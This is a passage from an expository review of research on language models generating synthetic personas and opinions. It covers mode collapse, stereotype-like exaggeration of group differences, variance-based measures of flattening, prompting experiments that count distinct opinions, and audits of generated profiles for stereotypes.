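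The list can itself be narrow. A collapsed model that gets the same prompt fifty times may return the same four opinions each time, the ones that usually appear together in writing about car bans. Asking for forty opinions at once doesn't easily solve this, because Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they requested too many in one reply.

### Why the matched persona is so often the distinctive one

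Even with a complete list of opinions, the model still has to describe who holds each one. This requires the probability that someone with a given view belongs to a particular group. Facts about opinion usually give the reverse, the probability that a member of a group holds a view (for example, 60% of shopkeepers oppose the ban). Converting one to the other requires knowing how large each group is.

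Here is an illustration with two groups.

| Group | Share of people | Hold the view | Holders per 1,000 people | Share of holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 30% | 60 | 27% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 160 | 73% |

Members of group A are more likely to hold the view, but nearly three-quarters of the people who hold it are in group B. A generator that sampled correctly would write a persona from group A 27% of the time. If it ignored the sizes of the groups and compared only the rates of 30% and 20%, it would do so 60% of the time. If it always chose the group most over-represented among holders, every persona would come from group A. If it always chose the most common group among holders, every persona would come from group B, which would also be wrong.

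Now suppose the generator also applies the distinctive-holder rule to people who do not hold the view. Group B is over-represented among them, so the generator puts them all in group B. If the builder gives each view its correct share, a synthetic population of 1,000 has 220 holders, all in group A, and 780 non-holders, all in group B. The totals look fine, since 22% hold the view, exactly as in reality, and group A makes up 22% of the population instead of 20%. But everyone in group A now holds the view and nobody in group B does, so a real difference of 10 percentage points between the groups has become a difference of 100.

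Economists have a model of human stereotypes with the same structure. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, took up an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge a group by the traits that set it apart. A type $t$ is representative of a group $G$, compared with another group $-G$, when the ratio

$$R(t) = \frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid -G)}$$

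is high. Their example is the belief that people in Florida are elderly. Only about 17% are, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, but the over-65s are the bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States.

In the model, people do not forget the true shares altogether. They give extra weight to representative types, and one version of the weighting is

$$P^{\text{st}}(t \mid G) \propto P(t \mid G)\,R(t)^{\theta},$$

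where $\theta$ is zero for an accurate observer and grows with the distortion. To apply this to matched personas, let $G$ be the people who hold the view and let the types be groups A and B. Group A makes up 27.3% of holders and 17.9% of non-holders, so its ratio is 1.52. For group B the ratio is 0.89. With $\theta = 1$, group A's share of the imagined holders rises from 27% to 39%, and with $\theta = 3$ it reaches 65%. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the share approaches 100%, which is the generator that picks group A every time.

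Bordalo and colleagues attribute the stereotype to the contrast with other groups, which they distinguish from mixing up the two conditional probabilities. Someone who mixed them up for Irish people and red hair would underestimate how many Irish people are red-haired, because the Irish are a tiny share of the world's population and so a small share of its redheads.

They also prove that if two groups rank the types in the same order of frequency, the most representative type of at least one group is not its most common, so it is a bad guide to that group. Opponents and supporters of the car ban are an example. Shopkeepers are a small minority of both, which is why Frank is such an unusual opponent. If the two groups instead rank the types in opposite orders, each group's most representative type is also its most common, and the stereotype is fairly accurate.

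People's judgments of a group also depend on what they compare it with. In an experiment with everyday objects, Bordalo and colleagues kept the group that participants judged the same but changed the group shown beside it. Participants' estimates shifted towards whatever the new comparison made distinctive. Opinion-first prompts usually ask for several views and their holders in one reply, so each persona appears next to its rivals. If models behave like the participants, writing personas together would make them differ more than writing each one separately.

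One reason to expect a language model to use something like the distinctive-holder rule is that "Describe the kind of person who would hold this view" sounds like a request for an explanation. Frank's hardware shop explains his view in a way that an office job would not. Human writers do this too. A journalist who quotes a shopkeeper on parking will normally mention the shop, but might not mention that another opponent works in insurance.

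Experiments on political parties support part of this account. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on scales of political opinion. They compared the answers with where real supporters of each party had placed themselves, and estimated an exaggeration factor $\gamma$ from

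$$\text{predicted mean}_R = (1+\gamma)\,\text{true mean}_R - \gamma\,\text{true mean}_D.$$

If Republicans actually averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would mean a predicted Republican average of 6. Human respondents who made the same predictions had an average $\gamma$ of 0.44. For the models it ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, so they exaggerated the real difference more than people did. The figures varied widely by topic. A party's platform may also be more extreme than its supporters, which would inflate $\gamma$ for both people and models. That does not explain why the models' figures were higher.

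These are older models, the newest from 2024, and the test goes from group to opinion. It shows that models overstate what makes a group distinctive, but matching a persona to an opinion requires the reverse step, which also depends on the size of each group. A builder who knows the group sizes can use Bayes' rule to calculate each group's share of the people who hold the opinion, draw a group according to those shares, and have the model write only the rest of the profile.

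### How a population can keep its spread and lose its individuals

The population in which everyone in group A held the view had the right number of holders, so a check on the overall result would have passed it. To detect the problem, one has to split the variance. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $G$ the person's group, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)\right]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G]\right)}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

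The share of variation that group membership explains, written $\eta^2$, is the between-group part divided by the total. In the example with groups A and B, the true share is about 0.9%, and in the synthetic population it is 100%.

The same thing can happen on a scale. Suppose equal numbers of renters and homeowners rate the car ban from 0 to 100.

| | Real people | Generated people |
| --- | --- | --- |
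| Mean for homeowners | 45 | 25.5 |
| Mean for renters | 55 | 74.5 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 24.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation overall | 25 | 25 |
| Share of variance between groups | 4% | 96% |

The overall mean and standard deviation are identical. A histogram would show the difference, because the generated people's ratings form two separate humps, but with a dozen groups instead of two, the humps could merge into a convincing curve. Within each group the generated people are almost interchangeable, so a builder who wanted to know what a homeowner in favour of the ban would say could not find one.

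*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured this share for four models, using the General Social Survey of American attitudes and the World Values Survey. In the American data, political leaning explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, it explained about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model. These are the most extreme cases, but the median increase across questions was still between about 3 and 14 percentage points in all but one setting, where most of the model's outputs were invalid. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers fairly well, especially when the prompt asked them for probabilities.

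Flattening can occur alongside the result that Chen and colleagues present as its opposite. The between-group share of variance rises when groups move apart, but also when the members of each group become more alike. If total variance stays the same, an increase from 1.5% to 67% means that variance within groups has fallen by about two-thirds.

Mode collapse can produce a high share even if the model's estimates for each group are accurate. If 51% of renters and 49% of homeowners favour the ban, a model that always gives each group's most common answer will produce renters who all favour it and homeowners who all don't, so home ownership will explain all the variation. This could account for some of the exaggeration when models give single answers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration with probability prompts.

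*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) gave models short descriptions of patients and asked for depression scores. It does not compare the spread of scores from repeated runs of one description with the spread in a real population, because those runs are not a sample of different people. It does compare demographic groups within one model. In the worst case, the model returned one repeated score in 58% to 75% of the groups.

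Variation within a group also doesn't prove that it contains different individuals. If every generated renter drew each rating at random from the same distribution, the ratings would vary but the renters would be interchangeable. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, had participants choose a colour to go with each word twice, so they could compare how much people differed from one another with how much each person's own answers varied. None of the ten models they tested matched the human population on that comparison. The versions with preference training were mostly no more varied than the versions without it, and were often less varied.

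### Does cross-entropy training flatten groups?

Some researchers trace flattening to an earlier stage than preference training. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that it results from loss functions such as cross-entropy, which reward a model for the more likely output and so erase differences within a group. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that generative models amplify the dominant patterns in their data even before preference training narrows their output further.

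Cross-entropy is the loss that base models minimise when they learn to predict text. For a true distribution $p$ and a model $q$ it is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + \operatorname{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the true distribution, which the model cannot change. The KL term is zero only when $q = p$. So the lowest possible loss belongs to the model that reproduces every opinion at its true frequency.

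If the true shares of three opinions are 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that matches them has a loss of 0.90. Sharpening the shares to 78%, 20% and 2% raises the loss to 1.02, and putting 98% on the top opinion and 1% on each of the others raises it to 1.85. Giving any of the three opinions zero probability would make the loss infinite. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's account would fit accuracy rather than loss, because always guessing the most common opinion is right 60% of the time, while guessing in the true proportions is right only 46% of the time.

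The claim therefore needs something besides the loss function. One candidate is that real models never reach the optimum. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied what happens short of it. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

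For 60%, 30% and 10% it is 0.46, and for the sharpened shares it is 0.65. They proved that

$$\left|C(p) - C(q)\right| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

so a model's variety has to approach the true level as its excess loss on that prompt approaches zero. The bound is loose, though. The sharpened model has an excess loss of 0.12, which would allow a gap of 0.35, and the actual gap is 0.19. Training also reduces the average loss over all text. Contested questions put to members of small groups are a tiny part of that text, so a model could be close to the optimum on average and far from it on those questions.

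Limited data does create some pressure towards narrowness. Suppose the truth is a 60–40 split, and two training runs give models with splits of 70–30 and 50–50. Their errors cancel out in the average probabilities but not in the collision probabilities, which are 0.58 and 0.50. The average is 0.54, compared with a true value of 0.52. Skobelev and colleagues write the general result as

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance across runs} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b,$$

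where $b$ is the average error in each probability. The first two terms cannot be negative, but the last can, and it is sometimes large enough to make the model too diverse. A model that gave three opinions equal shares when the truth was 60%, 30% and 10% would have a collision probability of 0.33, well below 0.46.

Their experiments found that models can be either too diverse or too narrow. Small models trained from scratch on an artificial language were too diverse with the least data and mostly too narrow with more. Of four existing models that wrote computer programs, two gave more varied solutions than human programmers and two gave less varied ones. On opinion surveys, three of the same four models began with median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. The fourth started closest to the human level, became much too narrow after a little fine-tuning, and recovered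 with more data. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

This is strong evidence against the idea that cross-entropy inevitably flattens groups, because the survey comparison used answers to one question within one demographic group, and ordinary cross-entropy training restored their variety. However, a model can match the collision probability and still get the opinions wrong. For example, a model that swapped the shares of a view held by 60% of people and a view held by 10% would still score perfectly.

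The training text may also be a cause. Even a perfect base model would reproduce the distribution of what people write, which may differ from the distribution of what they think. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that online text rarely records who wrote it. People tend to mention an identity when it bears on their argument, so "as a shopkeeper, I..." may usually introduce a complaint about lost trade, while a bookseller who likes the ban may write about café tables without mentioning the shop. A model that learned this text perfectly would then continue the phrase with opposition nearly every time, and training on more web text of the same kind would not help. The survey data that Skobelev and colleagues used did not have this problem, because it recorded each respondent's demographic group whether or not they would have mentioned it themselves.

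## Prompting experiments that count distinct opinions

Language models tend to return their most typical answer. If requesting a list avoids this, asking for many opinions at once should produce more distinct ones than asking for one at a time. Researchers have compared how varied the opinions are when they prompt models with lists, personas and simulated conversations. Some of their results depend heavily on how they decide whether two opinions are different.

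### Counting the values behind opinions

Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with models that are now old. They gave a model a statement, such as "It's good to be a hard worker", and asked for as many opinions on it as possible. Each opinion had to include a stance (agree or disagree), a reason, and a few words, called criteria, naming the values behind it. One agreeing opinion had the criteria productivity, success and goals, and one disagreeing opinion had work-life balance, burnout and stress. They hoped that naming the values would lead the model to base each opinion on different ones.

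To test this, they ran the same prompt with and without criteria and measured the average semantic distance between the reasons. These are the results for statements about social norms.

| Model | Without criteria | With criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 | 0.310 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.266 | 0.319 |
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 |

The criteria made almost no difference to GPT-4 but increased the distance for GPT-3 by more than a third.

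All of these prompts included an example list with five agreeing and five disagreeing opinions, and the example helped GPT-4 far more than the criteria did. With neither an example nor criteria, GPT-4's score was 0.318. Adding the example raised it by 0.07, and adding criteria as well raised it by only another 0.004. Perhaps the example showed the model that half of its list should disagree. Five examples produced less variety than one, and Hayati and colleagues suggest that the models then stayed too close to the examples.

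They next tried to find out when GPT-4 would run out of new values. They asked for one opinion, put it in the prompt and asked for more, three at a time, until they had 20. GPT-4 then grouped values with similar meanings, so that "joy" and "happiness" would count as one. Two people checked 1,159 of these groups and judged that about 81% contained words with similar meanings.

For social norms, the count levelled off at about 8 groups of agreeing opinions and 7 of disagreeing ones. For claims from Change My View, a debate forum on Reddit, it levelled off at about 7 on each side. For judging whether a text was hate speech, it levelled off at only 4 or 5, which Hayati and colleagues attribute to that task being less subjective. The limit of 20 opinions, or about ten per side, may partly explain the first two results, but it is less likely to explain the hate speech result, which was well below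 ten.

These are counts of values rather than opinions. One opinion usually has several criteria, each of which can add a group. Someone who opposes the car ban because of trade, parking and jobs would add three groups. Two supporters who both mention health would together add only one, even if one wants a permanent ban and the other wants it only at weekends. In another task, where the model continued a story, about 20 continuations produced 47 groups.

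Hayati and colleagues also paid crowd workers to write at least three opinions for each side, and used GPT-4 to extract the criteria from those opinions.

| Average number of groups | People | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social norms, agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms, disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Forum claims, agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Forum claims, disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

One worker usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, about two workers matched it, and a few together produced more. The workers were disproportionately white people with bachelor's degrees, so a more varied set of workers might have outperformed GPT-4 by a wider margin.

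A model can mention nearly as many values as people do and still miss many of theirs. On one measure of overlap, GPT-4's criteria matched people's 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones, even though GPT-4 had chosen the words that described the human opinions. When they disagreed with a norm, people most often cited personal growth, while the models cited freedom and autonomy.

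### Separating personas from conversation

Builders of simulations often add richer personas and more elaborate conversations at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which helped. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) varied the two separately, using seven models and 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots on subjects such as religion, gender and economic systems. Yao tested five levels of persona, each adding to the one before.

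| Level | What the prompt contains |
| --- | --- |
| None | "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Role | An occupation, such as elementary school teacher |
| Basic | Also a name, age, race, gender and location |
| Mid | Also education, income, marital status, religion and politics |
| Pro | Also a life story of about 150 words |

The four levels with personas describe the same 20 people. There are also three forms of interaction. In the simplest, each persona answers the question once. In self-prompting, the persona answers and is then asked twice, "What else do you think about this topic?" In a group discussion, five personas answer and then respond to one another for two more rounds.

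One answer can contain a dozen opinions, and discussions include many remarks like "I agree with Sarah". Yao therefore used another model to split every answer into separate opinions, meaning claims that someone could agree or disagree with. The model left out facts, practical advice and statements about the persona. Yao checked 398 extracted opinions and judged 98% of them correct. When a different model repeated the extraction on a sample of the questions, the conditions ranked in almost the same order.

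An embedding model then turned each opinion into a vector. The main measure of diversity is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average semantic distance between all pairs of opinions in a set:

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of opinions and $x_i$ is the vector for opinion $i$. A set does not score higher just because it is larger, so the measure can compare 15 answers with 60.

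The average distance between pairs of opinions can be higher for a set with fewer distinct opinions. Suppose one set has ten different opinions, each 0.4 away from all the others, so its score is 0.4. A second set has only two distinct opinions, 0.8 apart, each appearing five times. Of its 45 pairs, 25 are 0.8 apart and the other 20 are identical, so its score is $25 \times 0.8 / 45 = 0.44$.

For this reason Yao also grouped similar opinions into clusters and counted them, using random samples of equal size because larger sets tend to contain more clusters. But the count depends on how similar two opinions must be to share a cluster. For one model without a persona, the number of clusters per question before sampling rose from 61 to 183 as the required similarity increased from 0.55 to 0.75. The counts are useful for comparing prompts but don't measure the true number of distinct opinions.

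### One sentence of persona brings most of the gain

The table shows the mean pairwise distance when each persona answers once.

| Persona | Average of seven models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.599 | 0.629 | 0.577 | 0.535 |
| Role | 0.659 | 0.713 | 0.610 | 0.576 |
| Basic | 0.652 | 0.694 | 0.580 | 0.595 |
| Mid | 0.655 | 0.701 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
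| Pro | 0.672 | 0.722 | 0.597 | 0.616 |

On average, naming an occupation produced about four-fifths of the gain that a full life story produced over no persona. Llama was the exception, and about half of its gain came from details added after the occupation.

Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation reduced diversity in three of the seven models, and GPT-5.4-mini lost nearly all the diversity it had gained from the occupation alone. Diversity rose in two models and changed little in the other two. Yao suggests that an occupation leads the model to draw on a broad range of text, while demographic details may bring in stereotypes or limit the model to what seems consistent with them.

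A missing instruction may also explain some of the lost diversity. Yao's sample prompt with the teacher's occupation ends with "Respond from that perspective", but the one with the teacher's demographic details does not.

The models' answers to a question contained an average of 338 opinions without a persona and 204 with a persona that had a life story. But in samples of equal size, the personas with life stories produced 13% to 61% more clusters of opinions, so longer answers don't fully explain the extra variety.

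Yao recruited people to check whether the demographic details made answers narrower. Each of 42 pairs contained two answers to the same question, one from a persona with only an occupation and one from the same persona with demographic details added. Two raters per pair chose the answer with the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the occupation-only answer in 38% of judgements and the demographic answer in 29%, and called the two about the same in most of the rest. This matches the direction of the scores for some of the models, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.35$). The two raters agreed on only 52% of the pairs.

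The raters also compared occupations with life stories. They judged the occupation answer broader 44% of the time and the life-story answer broader 27% of the time, but this difference was not significant either. Life stories, however, had higher distance scores in most models. Raters were told to ignore biographical detail unless it introduced a new point, while an embedding model has no such instruction.

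Even a clear result would have been only indirect evidence, because raters compared single answers, while the distance score measures all 20 personas' answers together. Twenty people can hold very diverse opinions even if each person's opinion is narrow. The raters also did not compare answers with and without a persona, so they did not check the largest effect in the experiment.

### Instructions and temperature do little

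Yao tried four simple alternatives to personas. The table shows how much each one raised the mean pairwise distance compared with a plain prompt, averaged over the models Yao tested it on.

| Change to the prompt or settings | Average gain |
| --- | --- |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Mention that people vary in age, gender, politics and so on | 0.002 |
| Ask the model to consider diverse perspectives | 0.007 |
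| Assign one of five personalities | 0.025 |
| Name an occupation | 0.059 |

The temperature result agrees with what Singh and colleagues found when they collected varied answers for FSPO. In one of Yao's examples, the answers at the two temperatures began with nearly the same sentences.

Asking for diverse perspectives worked poorly, but this is not evidence against opinion-first generation, because the model wrote the 20 answers one at a time from the same prompt. It could mention several perspectives in each answer and repeat the same ones every time. The occupation test used 20 different prompts, and the result for personalities suggests that some of its gain may come from simply varying the prompt. Opinion-first generation would also vary the prompt, since it lists perspectives and uses a separate prompt for each.

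### Conversations and repeated runs

Both kinds of conversation produced more varied opinions than single answers did. With the same five personas and their life stories, self-prompting raised the distance by 0.053 and group discussion by 0.042. The first round alone produced at least 90% of the final distance in nearly every case that Yao broke down by round.

In samples of equal size, however, adding life stories increased the number of clusters by only 15% in group discussions, compared with 82% with self-prompting and 46% with single answers. When asked, for example, why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, the personas in the discussion settled on a common story, in which men learn about gender roles in childhood, the media reinforce them, and education and exposure are the remedy.

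Yao also changed the instructions for the second and third rounds, using five personas and one model. Telling the personas to seek agreement lowered the distance from 0.723 to 0.690. Telling them to bring out disagreements left it at 0.716, and telling them to contribute something nobody had yet said lowered it to 0.680. Yao suggests that the last instruction led the personas to add conditions and caveats to existing positions. These can still be important. For example, Margaret cannot get to hospital unless the car ban exempts disabled passengers.

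Yao claims that self-prompting and discussion produce largely different opinions. On average, 79% of the opinion clusters from one method had no close match in the other. Some mismatch happens by chance, so Yao randomly split one model's no-persona answers in half and found that about 30% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. Subtracting this leaves about 50%, and Yao concludes that roughly half of the opinions from each method are absent from the other.

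The 30% is probably too low for this purpose, because answers without personas are unusually alike and their two halves overlap a lot. Yao also reports a better comparison, in which the same five people held the same kind of discussion twice, once with their life stories and once with only the shorter profiles. About 77% of the clusters had no match in the other discussion. When discussion was compared with self-prompting for the same six models, the figure was 82%. Changing the form of conversation therefore left only about five percentage points more clusters unmatched than changing how the same people were described.

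Yao recommends running several forms of interaction and merging the results. That should widen the set of opinions, but running one form again with slightly different profiles, or adding more personas, might widen it almost as much. When Yao divided the 20 personas into random groups of five, 59% to 82% of the clusters in one group had no match in another, depending on the model.

### Lists, with and without probabilities

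None of Yao's prompts asked for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compares three prompts for open-ended questions that users had asked a chatbot. One asks for a single answer, one for two different answers, and one for every answer the model can give. Each prompt was run until it had produced 50 answers. The results are for a model picked at random from a pool of 18.

| Prompt | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) |
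| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All answers | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Asking for all the answers doubled the number of distinct ones, as the theory of lists predicts. It also lowered their quality, which fell further towards the end of each list. On another set of questions, the answers were about a third as long as those from the one-answer prompt. Shorter answers could be a problem for opinion-first generation, because a short opinion without a reason gives the model little to match a persona to.

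Running the same list prompt several times also tends to produce many duplicates. GPT-5.4 gave about seven answers per reply, so it needed about seven replies to reach 50, and only 27 of those were distinct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 24 distinct answers.

Using several models might help, because different models gave the best lists for different questions. The study scores a list by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the best possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%, and picking the best model for each question would have scored 33.0%. But the best model for each question is not known in advance, and using a program trained to predict it scored only 26.3%.

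Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of responses with a probability beside each. They report that it made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Much of that gain could come from the list alone, though they found that lists with probabilities were more diverse than plain lists.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* does not find the same advantage. It compares prompting a model for all the answers with prompting it for all the answers and their probabilities. The questions are either simple ones with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, or open-ended ones, such as a request for a joke. The table gives the scores after 50 answers.

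| Questions and model | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Fixed, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% |

Probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in the other three. The study also tried the wording that Zhang and colleagues used, adapted to ask for all the answers. With that wording, scores on the open-ended questions were almost the same with and without probabilities.

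The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured semantic distance and mostly asked for a few poems or jokes at a time, while the later tests asked for everything at once and took quality into account. Neither set used contested questions. Still, the evidence that asking for a list helps is stronger than the evidence that adding probabilities helps further, so a developer who only wants more distinct opinions can probably leave the probabilities out.

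Probabilities might also help estimate how common each opinion is. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, its probabilities, averaged over ten lists, were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. Such probabilities would help a pollster only if views appeared in the text roughly in proportion to how many people hold them.

### Different texts and different opinions

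A prompt can score well in these experiments by producing opinions that nobody holds. Among the 23 models tested with list prompts, a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo gave the largest number of distinct answers, 42.6 out of 50. Their average quality was 3.0, compared with 4.7 for GPT-5.4. Yao acknowledges that the distance score could also reward implausible or off-topic opinions. Hayati and colleagues say they did not test how closely the generated opinions resemble those of the real world, and suggest comparing them with surveys.

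The scores can also rise when only the subject matter changes. On the question about assertive women, one answer without a persona said that people often mistake assertiveness for aggression. An answer from a persona with a life story said that girls who speak up in class get called bossy, while boys who do the same get called leaders. The second answer adds a setting and uses different words, but anyone who agrees with one would probably agree with the other. A teacher will talk about classrooms and a nurse about hospitals, so naming an occupation may raise the scores partly by changing the setting.

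Yao repeated the analysis with two other embedding models and got similar rankings, so the results are unlikely to be specific to one model. But all three could measure differences in wording rather than opinion, as the embedding models that Blair and colleagues tested often did.

Some of Yao's questions also leave little room for disagreement. One is "What's wrong with capitalism?" and another is a request for an argument defending AI image generators. Twenty answers to the first might give twenty reasons to dislike capitalism without any of them supporting it.

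Another method starts from a list of known perspectives and checks which of them appear. Chen and Choi (2024) did this for search systems in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*. They took about 3,200 questions from surveys and debate sources, each with two or more opposing perspectives, and trained a language model to judge whether a document contained a given perspective. The search results contained every listed perspective for only about 40% of the questions.

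This method would identify a list of twenty complaints about capitalism as one-sided, because the opposing perspective would be missing. But even people find it difficult to decide whether a text contains a perspective, and the researchers' judgements agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56). The lists are also short, averaging 2.3 perspectives per question, and GPT-4 wrote many of the entries. If the list for the car ban contained only "for" and "against", including Maya and Frank would be enough for a perfect score, even if Margaret and Daniel were left out.

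## Audits of generated profiles for stereotypes

A list of opinions can include every known perspective on a question and still pair them with stereotyped personas. To audit a model for stereotypes, researchers have it write hundreds or thousands of profiles, changing one attribute of the person and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Then they compare the wording or traits with a baseline, which may be the model's profiles of another group or profiles that people wrote.

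In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked ChatGPT for 30-word texts about an African, Asian, Hispanic or White American man or woman, in 13 formats such as stories and biographies. They collected 500 texts for each prompt, 52,000 in all, and measured the cosine similarity of every pair from the same prompt. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, while the difference between women and men was only 0.04. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and ended with the hero bringing people together.

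The audit used ChatGPT's own portrayal of White Americans as its baseline. It therefore shows that ChatGPT portrayed some groups with less variety than others, but not whether its portrayals of any group were as varied as the real people in that group.

### Words that set a group apart

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) based their audit on markedness, the linguistic idea that speakers tend to name a group only when it departs from what they take as the default. An American writer may introduce "a Black lawyer", for example, but will rarely introduce "a white lawyer". The researchers used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." to collect 2,700 personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering five races or ethnicities and three genders. They then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in personas of other groups than in those of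 the defaults, white people and men.

The score for a word is

$$z = \frac{\log\dfrac{c_1+p}{N_1+P-c_1-p} - \log\dfrac{c_2+p}{N_2+P-c_2-p}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+p}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+p}}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the word's counts in the two sets of personas, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of words in them, and $p$ and $P$ are the same two figures for a background collection. A score above 1.96 counts as significant.

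If "resilience" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women, 5 times in 10,000 words about White women, and 60 times in a background collection of 100,000 words, its score is 2.7. A word that appears twice in the text about Black women, never in the text about White women, and twice in the background scores 0.8, because the background counts keep rare words from scoring highly by chance.

GPT-4's significant words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky". For Latina women they included "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm". The words for White personas, such as "blonde", "pale" and "freckles", mostly just described their colouring.

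A word list like this shows how the generated groups differ from one another, but real groups might differ in the same way. The researchers therefore compared the generated personas with descriptions from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans had described themselves both as they were and as a person of an imagined race. The generated personas contained more words from an existing list of stereotypes than the human descriptions did.

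The list measured stereotyping poorly. It counts "tall" and "athletic" as Black stereotypes, but GPT-3.5 used such words so often for White people that its White personas scored higher on Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. The list also misses phrases such as GPT-4's description of a Black woman's hair as a crown passed down through generations of strong women.

A model that writes as a Black woman is doing the same task as a White participant who imagined being Black, so comparing its profiles with the imagined descriptions shows whether it stereotypes more than people do. Checking whether the profiles are accurate requires comparing them with the self-descriptions.

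### Personas that crowd out the topic

When GPT-4 wrote an online comment about computers and electronics as "a person", it wrote about computers. When it wrote as a nonbinary person, it wrote mostly about identity. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call this caricature and measure it in two steps. They first train a classifier to tell the persona's answers from those of "a person". If it cannot, there is no caricature. Then they collect text from the persona with no topic and text on the topic with no persona, and use embeddings to place each answer on a line between the two. If $s$ is the average position of a set of texts, the score is

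$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{\text{persona and topic}} - s_{\text{topic only}}}{s_{\text{persona only}} - s_{\text{topic only}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the answers resemble anyone's answers on that topic, and a score of 1 means they resemble what the persona would say with no particular topic.

In forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores, while men and women had the lowest. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. This is mildly encouraging for opinion-first generation, because a persona commenting on a specific issue such as parking has less room to talk about their identity.

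The method can miss an obvious stereotype. When given no topic, GPT-4 answered as a woman by writing a delighted review of a new vacuum cleaner, yet the scores for women were low. The score measures how far an answer moves towards the model's own portrayal of the persona, so it doesn't show whether that portrayal is a stereotype.

### From a personality test to a person

Marked Personas and CoMPosT both tell the model which group the person belongs to, but a model writing a matched persona has to infer the group from other information. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference by giving 826 completed personality questionnaires to five models, none newer than 2024, and asking them to describe each person, including age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and occupation. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions about extraversion,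 neuroticism, psychoticism (which covers aggression and antisocial behaviour) and the tendency to give socially desirable answers.

The generated people were 28 to 32 years old on average, lived mostly in big American cities and tended to have jobs that require a degree. Four of the models made 89% to 100% of them white, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 62% white and 35% Asian. No model generated any Muslims or Jews. Given the same questionnaires, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 88% of the people women and Llama 3.2 3B made all of them men, so the models introduced much of this demographic skew.

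It is less clear what demographics the generated people should have had. The questionnaires were also synthetic. GPT-4o filled them in while simulating a group of Spanish students, about 79% of them women and most around 19 years old. The generated people are younger than adults in general but older than those students. The racial skew is harder to justify, because the models placed these people in cities like Chicago and New York, whose populations are far from 99% white.

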